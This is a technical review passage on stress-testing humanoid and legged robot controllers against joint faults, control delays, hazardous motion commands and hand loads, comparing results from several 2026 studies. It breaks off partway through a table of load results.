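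The torque-speed limit exists because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's. The motor's top speed without load is $\dot q_0$, and $c$ is the torque it loses for each unit of speed. With $\dot q_0 = 20$ radians per second and $c = 20$, the motor can still produce 100 newton-metres at 15 radians per second. If a high current $I$ through the battery's resistance $R$ pulls the voltage from 50 to 40 volts, $\dot q_0$ drops to 16 and only 20 newton-metres remain, so a one-fifth drop in voltage reduces the available torque by four fifths. A fast recovery step needs high current and high joint speed at the same time, so it can run into both limits.

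The formula for a locked joint comes from *TOLEBI* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the humanoid TOCABI. A simulated spring holds the joint at $q_{\text{lock}}$, its angle at the moment of failure. If the spring has the stiffness of the G1's knee, a load of 60 newton-metres still bends the joint by 11 degrees, whereas a jammed gearbox would barely move.

Definitions of weakening also differ. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1. On the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged Cassie, this value scales how far the policy can move the joint's target from its default angle. At zero health, the motor still pulls the joint towards the default angle with full strength. The paper calls such a joint fully disabled, but it can still carry weight, unlike a joint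 without torque.

### What a delay costs

If the robot's response starts late, the capture-point deviation grows by the factor $e^{\omega t_d}$ in the meantime. With $\omega = 3.7$ per second, delays of 20 and 60 milliseconds give

$$e^{3.7\times 0.02} = 1.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{3.7\times 0.06} = 1.25.$$

A sole as large as Kangaroo's lets the robot move its support point 10 centimetres forwards or 4.5 centimetres sideways. To stop without a step, the robot has to respond before the deviation exceeds that distance. For a 35 kg robot, this limits the push it can absorb:

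| Delay | Largest forward push (N·s) | Largest sideways push (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 5.8 |
| 20 ms | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| 60 ms | 10.4 | 4.7 |

A delay of 60 milliseconds thus uses up a fifth of the robot's reserve. Longer delays can topple it without any push. Under the simple balance rule from the sensor example, which moves the support point to twice the capture point's distance from the middle of the foot, the motion obeys

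$$\dot\xi(t) = \omega\,\big[\xi(t) - 2\,\xi(t-t_d)\big].$$

Small errors die out as long as the delay stays below about 0.16 seconds. Beyond that, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next sway, and the swings grow. With a rule that moves the support point to three times the distance, the limit drops to 0.12 seconds. Tuning a controller to react harder may therefore make it more sensitive to delay.

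### A faulty leg under a robot that reaches

A robot that reaches for an object often leans over one leg, which is dangerous if that leg is faulty. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a Go2 with a robot arm on its back. One network uses the five latest body measurements to estimate which of the 12 leg joints is faulty. In a simulated test, it found the right joint within about 0.05 seconds. To reduce the weight on the faulty leg, a second network adjusts the lean that the arm's policy commands. When a front calf joint kept only a quarter of its torque, the adjustment cut that leg's share of the weight from 30% to 20%.

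In training, the team weakened joints at random, usually all three in one leg. They then tested single-joint faults in simulated trials of walking and reaching. When one joint produced no torque, the robot stayed up in 81% of trials on average, compared with 29% for an existing controller without fault handling. Calf joint faults were the hardest, with the robot staying up in 67% to 69% of trials, compared with 88% to 90% for hip joint faults.

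The real robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. The researchers ran 20 attempts for each type of fault and each of three table heights. In each pair of numbers, the first is the number of attempts without a fall, and the second is the number of successful placements.

| Table height | Weakened joint | Joint without torque | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
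| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

These are the strongest hardware data among the 2026 fault studies discussed here. The team simulated locked joints by keeping the commanded angle within 0.05 radian of a fixed value, a fault the policy had not trained with. With a locked joint at the highest table, the robot survived 14 out of 20 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 88%, so it does not support Zhong and colleagues' claim that their framework "guarantees" 70% survival.

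The simulation and hardware results also differ on which fault is worse. In simulation, the robot survived locked joints more often than joints without torque (91% against 81%). On hardware, locked joints led to 10 falls in 60 attempts and joints without torque led to 5. This difference could be due to chance or to the choice of joint, because the paper's hardware examples show a locked calf joint and a thigh joint without torque.

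### Separate experts for separate faults

A robot that has lost a leg has to move quite differently from a healthy one, and a single network may struggle to learn both. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) trained a Go2 policy with separate branches, called experts, for four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A fault detector selects one expert at a time.

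Across 8,192 simulated robots, the experts earned about the same reward as a single network without faults. They earned more under every fault, and the advantage was largest when both hind legs were disabled. Experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single network with 128.

However, reward does not measure how often the robot falls. With both hind legs disabled, the robot often drags its body along the ground, which would be a fall under most definitions used for humanoids. On hardware, a Go2 crossed rocks with all legs working, dragged itself over flat ground with both hind legs switched off, and crossed the rocks again on three legs. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so these tests show that the method can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

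An adversary could also target the detector. If a sensor error makes it select the wrong expert, the robot moves as if a healthy leg had failed.

### Step timing on a 68 kg robot

Heavy robots are less able to take quick corrective steps, because their legs have more inertia and their motors have less spare torque. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) therefore let the policy controlling Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, set the stepping frequency as well as the joint targets.

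In each simulated training episode, one random joint lost torque at a random moment. At first the joint kept 25% of its torque. Each successful episode with that joint lowered this by 1.25 percentage points, so it lost all its torque only after at least 20 successes. After a front knee failed in one simulated test, the policy raised the stepping frequency while Kyon stood on one leg and lowered it while Kyon stood on two. This fits the pendulum model, in which a quick step leaves the error less time to grow.

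The team tested each version of the policy on 1,024 simulated robots, and knee faults were generally the hardest to survive. Power loss always came five seconds into the test, so the experiment did not systematically vary when in the stride it happened. In simulation, the policy received the ground heights around each foot, with only slight noise added during training. The real Kyon did not have these measurements and walked only on flat ground, where it kept going after a rear knee lost power. The paper gives no trial count for this test either.

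The researchers also ran the simulated robot through Kyon's communication software, which added timing differences that training had not included. The policy still handled stairs and 13° ramps, but they did not increase the delay until the robot fell.

### Why two legs make faults harder

A four-legged robot can limp, but a humanoid that lifts its faulty leg has to hop. In *Saving the Limping*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk with locked joints and transferred the controller to a real robot without further tuning.

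Lee and colleagues therefore trained TOCABI to keep using both legs. They gave 90% of the simulated robots a fault in one random leg joint, which either locked or lost all torque, and added pushes once the robots lasted more than 24 seconds on average. When they removed the reward for following a normal gait, the policy settled into a crouch that did not transfer to the real robot. They tested the framework on the real TOCABI as it walked on a flat floor and down stairs. The framework's fault estimator detects that a joint is faulty but not whether it has locked or lost torque, although a locked knee can bear weight and one without torque buckles.

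Zhang and colleagues measured how much training with random faults helps the simulated Cassie. On flat ground, a policy trained without faults earned an average reward of 14.9. Training with random faults raised this only to 16.9, but a policy that also estimated each joint's health earned 52.1. However, in about 16% of the fault conditions, the policy that estimated joint health did not outperform the one trained without faults.

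### What a search would add

Randomly sampled faults cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested all 48 combinations of one joint and one health value. With eight degraded joints, there are about 32 million combinations, and they tried 256 per task. In their torque attack, Otomo and colleagues searched for a harmful factor for every joint but kept those factors constant throughout the walk.

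In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a greedy method to search for the most damaging set of joint failures. The method finds the single joint whose failure does the most harm, keeps it broken, and then looks for the worst second joint. For a robot with 12 joints, this takes 23 tests instead of the 66 needed to try every pair. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not find the worst case. It can miss a pair of joints whose failures are harmless alone but disastrous together. Their four-legged robot walked only in simulation, and the search did not vary the moment of failure or add pushes.

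The timing of a fault matters because each kind causes harm in a different part of the stride. If the supporting knee goes free 0.3 seconds before the other foot lands, the body can drop by up to 44 centimetres, compared with about 1 centimetre if it goes free 0.05 seconds before. A locked knee may have little effect while the leg carries weight, but it can trip the robot when the leg swings forwards and cannot bend.

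A weak ankle motor can go unnoticed during normal standing until the robot is pushed. A 35 kg robot standing on one leg needs about 34 newton-metres of ankle torque to shift its support point by 10 centimetres. An ankle that can produce 50 newton-metres does this easily. At half strength it can produce only 25, and the largest forward push the robot can absorb without stepping falls from 13.0 to 9.4 newton-seconds. Adding a 60-millisecond delay lowers the limit further, to 7.6. Testing each problem separately could miss this combined effect, as with the combined attacks on ANYmal.

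None of these fault studies searches over the joint, the moment and the push together, but the search is small if each case has one fault and one push. Twelve leg joints, three kinds of fault and 25 moments within a step make 900 faults, and pairing each with the 1,000 pushes from the earlier example makes 900,000 cases. A simulator with 4,096 parallel robots could run each case once in 220 batches of ten seconds, or about 37 minutes of simulated time, so a tester needs a trained adversary only for longer sequences.

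Saturation, the torque-speed limit and voltage sag need their own tests because the *FT-WBC*, mixture-of-experts and Kyon experiments do not isolate any of them as a cause of falls. Zhang and colleagues leave response delays and combined sensor and motor faults to future work.

### How often do joints fail?

None of these studies reports a fault rate measured on deployed robots. The 90% in *TOLEBI* is a training setting, chosen so that the policy trains on enough faults.

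Measured rates of joint faults and pushes would help testers decide which combinations of the two deserve attention. Suppose each of a humanoid's 29 joints fails once in 10,000 hours, and the robot receives one hard push an hour. A fleet would then have about 290 joint faults in 100,000 hours of operation, with about an 8% chance that a push comes within a second of at least one fault occurring. But if each robot keeps walking for ten minutes after its fault, about 48 pushes would hit a robot with a faulty joint. Under these assumptions, testers should worry more about pushes on a robot already walking with a faulty joint than about a push at the instant of failure.

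Faults and pushes are probably related, although the estimate treats them as independent. Zhong and colleagues note that long periods of leaning put sustained loads on particular joints and can overheat their motors. A hard push also demands high torque from joints that may already be worn. Fleet operators could measure the connection if their logs recorded the phase of the stride and the joint's load, temperature and remaining torque at each failure.

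## Which commands and reference motions make a humanoid fall?

A command can make a humanoid fall even when its motors work and its sensors are accurate. Many current controllers accept almost any recorded or live human movement as a command, so testers can search for commands that cause falls, as well as pushes and faults.

### How motion tracking works

In GigaBrain-WBC-0.5, the controller by Cheng and colleagues, the policy receives ten frames of the reference motion at a time, 20 milliseconds apart. Each frame gives the angles of all 29 joints and the orientation and movement of the body as a whole. In training, each tracked quantity earns the policy a reward of

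$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\|e\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e$ is the difference between the robot and the reference, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the difference grows. For the head and wrists, $\sigma$ is 10 centimetres, so an error of 10 centimetres still earns 37% of the full reward and an error of 20 centimetres only 2%.

The policy learns to balance because a robot on the floor matches most references poorly, although none of the reward terms measures balance directly. If a reference leads into a fall, matching it conflicts with staying upright.

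### How a command can topple a robot

Some reference motions require more force than the robot can produce. For a robot to rise 1 metre after a push-off of 25 centimetres, its legs have to press on the ground with an average force of five times its weight, or about 1,700 newtons for a 35 kg robot.

A sudden switch between two harmless clips can also be impossible to follow. Suppose the robot is walking at 1 metre per second when the reference changes to quiet standing. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres high and directly above the supporting foot, the capture point is 27 centimetres ahead, but a sole like Kangaroo's extends only 10 centimetres forward. The robot has to take another step, and the standing clip doesn't contain one. A controller that receives only a commanded speed of zero has an easier task because it can choose its own steps.

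References taken from video often contain feet that slide. If a planted foot drifts 10 centimetres during a 0.4-second step, the policy earns the most reward by dragging a foot that is bearing weight at 0.25 metres per second. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that average pose error can hide this fault. Six robotics researchers compared pairs of simulated motions and preferred the one with the lower joint-angle error in 80% of comparisons. A learned score that also used contact forces and up to five seconds of movement agreed with them in 91%.

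Live teleoperation adds a delay. The software of Cheng and colleagues holds back the operator's movements by 0.2 seconds to supply ten future frames. An error in the capture point doubles in that time, so the operator's corrections come too late to help with most stumbles. The robot may also fall if the operator sits down on a chair and the robot has no chair behind it.

### Searching clips, edits and live commands

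A tester can search a library of recorded clips for those that the controller fails to follow. The library is finite, so the tester can simulate every clip if necessary. According to *OneSteer*, an earlier system called Extreme-RGMT does so, with five simulated runs per clip.

Testers can search a much larger space of motions by editing a clip's speed, its joint angles or the moment of a cut. *Heracles* (2026), from the X-Humanoid project team, tests one such edit by replacing smooth clips with a series of still poses and abrupt jumps between them, but it does not search for the most harmful jumps.

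A search over edits also needs a suitable disturbance budget. The size of an edit is a poor measure of how strongly it disturbs the robot, because the tracker may follow the edit only in part. *OneSteer* edited walking clips so that the robot would duck under a bar at 1.25 metres. At the deepest point, the edit lowered the pelvis by 6.2 centimetres, but the tracker lowered it by only 1.0.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MimicX* that reference motions made from video can look plausible and still fail repeatedly at the same transition. Their software finds the first failure in a run and examines the 40 control steps (0.8 seconds) on either side. They use this window to retrain the policy, but a tester could narrow the search by concentrating edits there.

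A live velocity command sets only forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Shi and colleagues let their adversary choose such commands for a four-legged robot. *OneSteer* tests a humanoid with 64 preset sequences, in which the command changes every 1.5 to 3 seconds and forward speeds go up to 1.2 metres per second. A search would instead choose each new command based on the robot's current state. With seven possible commands and a change every half second, there are $7^{20}$, or about 80 quadrillion, possible sequences in ten seconds, which is too many for a grid search. The humanoid studies described here search for failures only among whole motion clips.

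### Ranking clips by how much the plans disagree

The controller in *OneSteer* turns random noise, the robot's state and the reference into a plan for the next 0.96 seconds. To rate a clip, the software keeps the state and reference fixed and generates eight plans from eight noise inputs. It calculates the standard deviation of each joint angle across the plans, averages over joints and future moments, and repeats this ten times per second of the clip. The score is the 95th percentile of these averages, so a short difficult passage can give an otherwise easy clip a high score. The software needs no simulation because it uses the reference in place of the robot's state.

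The noise contains no information about the future, so a perfectly trained network would produce nearly the same plan each time. Disagreement among the eight plans therefore indicates that the network has learned this motion badly. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has learned the motion well, because all eight plans can be wrong in the same way.

The team scored 7,884 clips, and the controller failed on 537 of them in simulation. They compared the ranking with four alternatives, three of which are in the table below. A critic is a network trained alongside the controller to predict future reward. Imagined rollouts run the controller inside a learned model of the robot's physics. Rarity measures how unusual a motion is within the library.

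| Score | AUC | Failures among the top 2% of clips | Share of all failures in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between plans | 0.83 | 91% | 50% |
| Critic | 0.86 | 85% | 42% |
| Imagined rollouts | 0.91 | 93% | 52% |
| Rarity | 0.81 | 23% | 23% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 7% | 5% |

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of false alarms. It has a simpler meaning as a probability:

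$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(S_{\text{failed clip}} > S_{\text{successful clip}})$$

Here $S$ is the score, and both clips are drawn at random. The 537 failures and 7,347 successes form 3.9 million pairs, and the failed clip has the higher disagreement score in 83% of them. AUC measures the whole ranking, but for a tester with time for only 158 clips, what matters is how well the score picks out failures in the top 2%. Rarity has almost the same AUC as disagreement but is nearly useless for choosing those clips.

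The 2% of clips with the highest scores contain only about 27% of all failures, and half of all failures are outside the top 5%. Unusual motions on which the plans agreed failed 6.1% of the time, close to the 6.8% average for the whole collection, so a low score is not a reason to skip testing an unusual clip.

Scoring also saves only a modest amount of computation at this scale. It takes about 0.08 seconds per clip, or about ten minutes for the collection. Simulating each clip once takes 2.4 times as long, so a tester can still simulate them all. Scoring saves more if each clip needs several runs, which is probably the case, because about 12% of the failures disappeared when the team ran the same controller again.

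The team also retrained the controller on 329 highly ranked clips, which fixed 48% of its failures. Retraining on 329 random clips from the same pool fixed 35%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the ranking. Disagreement between plans fell by only about 7% even though nearly half the failures were gone, so disagreement helps find failures but doesn't measure how much the controller has improved.

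### What a tracking benchmark counts as failure

*HumanTracker* provides about 153 hours of motion from 24 professional performers, divided into some 25,000 clips. It applies SONIC's height limit of 0.25 metres to the pelvis, ankles and wrists, and a run also fails if the pelvis is rotated by more than 1 radian (57 degrees) from its target. Liu and colleagues tested four published controllers in simulation on clips that they had set aside:

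| Controller | Daily | Highly dynamic | Interaction | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMT | 17.0% | 36.2% | 81.4% | 0.0% |
| TWIST2 | 60.1% | 39.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| SONIC | 93.8% | 82.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% |
| Humanoid-GPT | 94.4% | 86.9% | 97.2% | 32.9% |

The "ground" clips involve kneeling, sitting, rolling and getting up. The low figures show that these controllers cannot follow such movements. They don't measure how often the robot falls, because a robot that stays on its feet while the reference lies down also counts as a failure.

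If failures are equally likely at every moment, GMT fails about once every 14 seconds in highly dynamic movements, such as jumps and kicks, and once every 19 seconds in daily movements. Its result for daily movements looks worse because those clips last 33 seconds on average, compared with 15 for the highly dynamic ones, so there is more time to fail. A search that ranks clips by whether they contain any failure will favour long clips for the same reason.

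### Impossible references and robots on the floor

Cheng and colleagues tested their controller on 136 reference clips chosen for being physically implausible: the body passes through itself, a support is missing or the motion does not suit the robot's build. The controller succeeded on 83.1% of them, compared with 70.6% for Humanoid-GPT, 67.6% for HoloMotion-1 and 50.0% for SONIC.

The paper defines success on this test in two ways. In the main text, a run succeeds if the robot avoids falls and dangerous collisions. The appendix adds that a run fails if the trunk strays too far from the reference motion, which would penalize a robot for sensibly not following an impossible motion. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing which definition produced the figures.

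A second test used ordinary reference motions but started the robot in a fallen pose. The new controller, which Cheng and colleagues had trained from fallen poses, got up and resumed tracking in 99.3% of trials. The other three controllers did so in 0.7% to 5.9%. When Cheng and colleagues removed both this training and the new controller's predictions of future states and commands, its recovery rate dropped to 9.6%. The test therefore mainly shows that a controller can learn to get up if its training includes fallen poses.

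Their controller also contains a command filter. The policy translates each reference into 64 numbers, $z$, and predicts which values are likely next, given what the robot has recently felt. The prediction consists of four clusters. The filter picks the cluster that best matches the command and measures the distance $M$ from its centre $\mu$, counting each of the 64 differences in predicted standard deviations. If $M$ exceeds 3, the filter replaces the command with

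$$z^* = \mu + \frac{3}{M}\,(z-\mu).$$

A command at distance 6 moves halfway back to the centre. In one simulated example, the robot fell attempting an impossible spinning kick. With the filter on, it turned without kicking.

With 64 independent numbers, a typical command from an accurately predicted cluster would lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so a filter with a limit of 3 would alter nearly every command. Yet tracking of ordinary motions hardly changed when the team raised the limit, which suggests that the predicted clusters are much wider than the real ones. The limit of 3 is therefore not the statistical safety margin it resembles. A limit of 1 raised success on implausible clips by 2.2 percentage points but added 47 millimetres to the average position error on ordinary motions.

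Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter detects unfamiliar commands rather than dangerous ones. It can weaken a rare but safe movement and pass a familiar one that is dangerous at that moment. A tester can use the condition $M \le 3$ as the limit on disturbances in a search. Any fall found within that limit is one the filter does not prevent.

### Whose failure is it?

In the *OneSteer* comparison of trackers, 18 of the 512 test clips show people using stairs, ladders or boxes that were missing from the simulation, which had only a flat floor. Every tracker failed all 18. A search that counts failures would select these clips first and reveal little about the controllers. The larger collection of 7,884 clips also included movements with objects, so some of the top-ranked failures may have the same cause.

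As with terrain, a second controller that succeeds on the same robot shows that a reference is possible. For a tennis swing taken from video, policies trained in the ordinary way lasted to the end in one of nine runs. After Liu and colleagues retrained them with *MimicX* on the same reference, they lasted to the end in all nine, so the controller had caused the earlier failures. Every policy still failed on a football-juggling reference, and either the motion or the training could be at fault. For dance and kung fu clips, the team combined the new method with repaired references, so the gains could come from either or both.

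A controller is not at fault for failing to follow an impossible reference. But a robot that is standing still when told to make an impossible jump is in a viable state, because it can remain standing. By this standard, if it falls, the fall counts against the controller whatever the command was.

*Heracles* applies this principle by rewriting the reference. A network trained on human motion sits between the command and the tracker. Every 0.04 seconds, it compares the robot's state with the reference and plans the next 0.2 seconds. It passes the command on almost unchanged when the two agree, and otherwise substitutes a movement that leads back towards the reference, such as a recovery step. The X-Humanoid team argues that a tracker that keeps trying to match the exact pose after a hard push can speed up the fall.

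In simulation, this layer raised the share of frames in which the robot stayed near the reference from 87.2% to 90.6% over 101 clips. On clips of lying down and getting up, the share rose from 48.2% to 90.0%. If such clips made up about 8% of all frames, they would account for the entire overall gain. However, the layer increased joint error by 12%. Because it responds to the gap between the robot and the reference, it can smooth an abrupt jump in the reference immediately, but it may not alter a smooth movement into an unbalanced pose until the robot is already off course.

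The opposing view is that software should reject bad commands before they reach the tracker. *HumanTracker* applies this approach to its test data by removing clips with floating bodies, feet below the floor or broken contacts. An upstream filter can use cameras and knowledge of the task, so it could detect that a chair is missing before the robot sits. A tracker without a camera can detect this only when the expected contact does not happen. Rejecting a command is also more predictable for an operator than having the robot perform a different movement without warning.

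A filter that checks only the command cannot detect that the robot has just been pushed or has lost torque in a knee. Cheng and colleagues add that an emergency stop can be unsafe during a dynamic movement or on difficult ground. A robot walking at 1 metre per second still has to take its next step after the software rejects a command. Upstream checks are therefore better suited to catching motions that rely on missing furniture or require impossible jumps, while the tracker must still keep the robot balanced.

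This division also affects how to score a test. Tracking accuracy is meaningful only on references that some controller has completed, but falls should count on all references. The frozen system under test should include any layer that filters or rewrites commands, because that layer may block or change a command that would topple the tracker alone, and it may also cause new falls.

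## How do loads and contact forces upset a humanoid that works with its hands?

A robot can follow a sensible command and still fall because of what it is holding. In loco-manipulation (walking or balancing while handling objects), forces on the hands can last for minutes and then vanish within a few hundredths of a second. The robot leans to balance such a force, and when the force changes, the lean can topple it.

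### How a box uses up the room for balance

Suppose a 35 kg robot holds a 5 kg box whose centre of mass is 0.4 m ahead of the robot's own. The combined centre of mass then lies further forward by

$$\Delta x = \frac{m_{\text{box}}\,d}{m_{\text{robot}}+m_{\text{box}}} = \frac{5\times 0.4}{35+5} = 0.05\ \text{m}.$$

On soles as long as Kangaroo's, the support point can move about 10 cm forwards from the middle of the foot, and the 5 kg box uses half of that distance. With a box of about 12 kg, a robot that didn't change its posture would tip over its toes. If the robot leans back by 5 cm while holding the 5 kg box, the combined centre of mass returns to above the middle of the feet.

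Horizontal forces also require a lean. If a door pushes back on the hands with force $F$ at height $h$, the robot's centre of mass has to be ahead of its support point by

$$d = \frac{F\,h}{m\,g}.$$

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), a controller for carrying heavy objects, uses this balance to shift the planned footsteps during training. It also corrects the capture point for the load. Without this correction, a robot that leans correctly into a load appears to be about to fall.

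### When the force changes

If the 5 kg box slips from the hands, the robot's own centre of mass and capture point are left 5 cm behind the middle of its feet. If the pressure under the soles stays in the middle, the capture point reaches the heels after 0.19 seconds, or about nine policy steps. With a 10 kg box, the robot has to lean back almost 9 cm to hold it, so the capture point reaches the heels in only 0.03 seconds. Once the capture point passes the heels, the robot can stay up only by stepping backwards. The arms make matters worse because their motors keep pushing upwards as if the box were still there.

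If the contents of the 5 kg box slide 20 cm to one side, the combined centre of mass moves 2.5 cm sideways, more than half the 4.5 cm between the middle and the edge of a sole 9 cm wide. A bag hanging 25 cm below the hand swings once a second. A robot taking two steps a second sways sideways at the same rate, so each sway can add to the swing. The robot in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) got up from the floor with a swinging, deforming 2.7 kg load, on both a flat mat and slippery plastic sheets. This result is encouraging for recovery after a fall, but it does not show which swings cause falls.

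Leaning further into a door helps a humanoid push it open but makes it harder to keep its balance when the latch gives way. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports forces of up to 40 newtons for real humanoids opening doors. To push that hard with its hands at a height of 1 m, the 35 kg robot must hold its centre of mass 12 cm ahead of the centre of pressure under its feet. If it keeps that pressure in the middle of its feet, its centre of mass is already beyond its toes, and it has to step as soon as the latch gives way. If it stands almost upright with the pressure at its heels, it can absorb the release by shifting the pressure forwards, but a slightly stiffer door would tip it backwards.

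If a robot is walking at 0.5 metres per second when the handle it is holding jams, the handle must supply an impulse of 17.5 newton-seconds to stop the whole body. That equals the push in the earlier examples, but it acts at the hand, so it also twists the robot. A stiff arm adds to the problem. If the arm behaves like a spring of 400 newtons per metre and the hand's target position keeps moving at 0.25 metres per second, the pull grows by 100 newtons every second while the hand is stuck.

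Doors combine several of these problems. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) lists a spring-loaded handle, the door's circular path and the forces from its hinges. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "not reliably" when a reporter asked whether Digit could handle any set of stairs or doorway.

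A person who lets go of a shared load can tip the robot forward. Suppose the two carry a 2 m, 6 kg board between them, and the robot supports 3 kg with its hands 0.4 m ahead of its centre of mass. If the person lets go and the robot keeps its grip, it holds all 6 kg, with the middle of the board 1.4 m ahead of its centre of mass. The weight it holds doubles, but the tipping effect grows sevenfold. The combined centre of mass moves from 3 to 20 cm ahead of the robot's own, so the robot's best option may be to let go too.

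*H2-COMPACT* (2025) trained a robot to carry objects with a human partner by applying random vertical forces of up to 15 newtons to each wrist. The combined maximum of 30 newtons is roughly the robot's half of this board's weight, but less than the full weight it holds after the release. Vertical forces at the wrists also don't reproduce the leverage of the board's far end.

### Pushing the trunk is not enough

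A force at the hand usually acts higher up or further out than one at the trunk, so a push test on the trunk can miss a weakness. *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026) provides the clearest hardware evidence. A comparison controller that had not trained with hand forces succeeded in 16 of 20 trials when people pulled or pushed the trunk, but in only 10 of 30 when the force acted through the hands. The paper's controller succeeded in 19 of 20 and 27 of 30. Only the difference at the hands is too large to be chance. The team measured the pulls with a force gauge but did not measure the pushes, which they applied by hand.

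*FAME* (Pudasaini, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in keeping the full-size Unitree H1-2 standing. In simulation, with random hand forces and five fixed arm poses, its policy succeeded in 73.8% of trials, compared with 51.4% for a version trained only with gradually increasing forces and 29.4% for the base policy.

*TACT-ful* (2026) varied both the position and the weight of the load on simulated terrain. Its policy succeeded in 50% of trials with 15 kg at the pelvis, 37% with 20 kg at the pelvis, and 65% with 10 kg at the wrist. The wrist load was also the lightest, so the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of weight.

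### Training the legs against moving arms

Moving the arms disturbs the legs even when the hands are empty. *HAFO* trains one network for the arms and another for the legs at the same time. The arm network is rewarded for following recorded human movements, not for making the robot fall, although the paper calls the upper body adversarial. The disturbances come from randomly chosen movements, random forces on the hands, and a simulated spring that pulls on the body. The spring's attachment point, rhythm and time of disappearance vary, so the policy is also trained on sudden releases.

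In the eight-direction push tests on the simulated G1, HAFO withstood stronger constant and one-second forces than the comparison controllers in most directions, though not all. The paper shows these limits only in a plot. One second is almost four times the pendulum's time constant of 0.27 seconds, so the robot has to respond to either force while it lasts. The main difference between the tests is that the one-second force then stops, possibly while the robot is still leaning against it. On the real G1, the reported load measurements used 1 kg in one or both hands, about a fifth of the 50 newtons per hand in simulation.

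Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, a different team from the ETH group, go further with their system ALMI. They define two opposing games between a leg policy $\pi^l$ and an arm policy $\pi^u$:

$$\max_{\pi^l}\min_{\pi^u} V^l(\pi^l,\pi^u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi^u}\min_{\pi^l} V^u(\pi^l,\pi^u)$$

Here $V^l$ is the expected total reward for following speed commands, and $V^u$ is the expected total reward for accurate arm movements. The arms act to disrupt the walking in the left-hand game, and the legs act to disrupt the arm movements in the right-hand game.

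Solving both games exactly would take two pairs of networks, because arms trained to disrupt the legs cannot also move accurately. The researchers also found that an unrestrained arm adversary ended episodes early or hit the robot's own legs. They therefore train a single pair and let the opponent vary only its commands. While the legs learn, the fixed arm policy performs recorded movements, and while the arms learn, the fixed leg policy follows increasingly difficult speed commands.

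To choose the arm movements, the team measures how long the robot survives each one and sorts them from easy to hard. Training moves on to harder movements when the robot lasts at least 80% of the maximum time on average, and otherwise returns to easier ones. Once the legs can handle every movement on the list, the software makes the movements larger. The table gives survival rates for the simulated H1-2 on 1,122 recorded clips, where "hard" includes faster walking, rougher ground and pushes.

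| Leg policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 100% | 92.7% | 87.4% |
| After round 2 | 100% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| After round 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Without sorting by difficulty | 99.95% | 96.5% | 84.8% |

Sorting clearly helped on the hard setting. The gain from repeated rounds is harder to interpret because later policies had also trained for longer. The paper proves that the original game approaches an equilibrium, but the proof does not cover the simplified version that produced these results. The tests also did not include weights in the hands or a search for the arm movement that would topple the robot under the finished leg policy.

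### Estimating the load

A policy that knows the force on its body can lean before the load pulls it over. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, calculate this force from the robot's own mechanics, without force sensors. Their software compares the robot's measured momentum with the momentum that its motors and gravity should produce. It attributes the difference to a disturbance $\tau_e$ and updates its estimate $\hat\tau_e$ according to

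$$\dot{\hat\tau}_e = K_o\,(\tau_e - \hat\tau_e).$$

The policy receives the estimate along with its usual measurements. In simulation, the team applied up to 60 newtons to the trunk of a G1, although training had only used forces up to 40. The policy kept its speed and direction better than a version without the estimate. On the real G1, they hung 1, 2 or 4 kg from one hand. The version without the estimate sagged towards the weight, while ADAPT leaned away from it and walked straighter. Each hardware condition had three runs, and the tests measured drift and speed errors, not falls.

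Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes in load are the weak point of their estimate. On the robot, $K_o$ is 3 per second, so the estimate takes a third of a second to cover 63% of a change. When the 5 kg box slips, the capture point reaches the heels after 0.19 seconds. The estimate then still contains 57% of the box's load, and a further filter adds delay. The policy's other measurements respond faster, but they have to outweigh an estimate that still biases the policy toward leaning back. Estimating steady loads more accurately does not remove this problem. *FORGE* (2026) combined a calculated estimate with a learned one and cut the typical error from 3–5 newtons to 1–2, but this was under staged loads.

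### Carrying heavier things

Dang and colleagues tested the HULK controller on a simulated G1 with 10 kg on each forearm, more than half the robot's own weight in total. They increased the load over two seconds and waited another two before the robot had to walk, so the test measured steady carrying. In separate tests without that load, the best version of HULK withstood one-second pushes of 130 newtons in every direction tried. That was the largest force tested, so its limit may be higher. Two competing controllers withstood 80 newtons and a third withstood 50.

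On the real G1, the team raised the load until each controller failed:

| Task | HULK's largest load | Best competitor's largest load |
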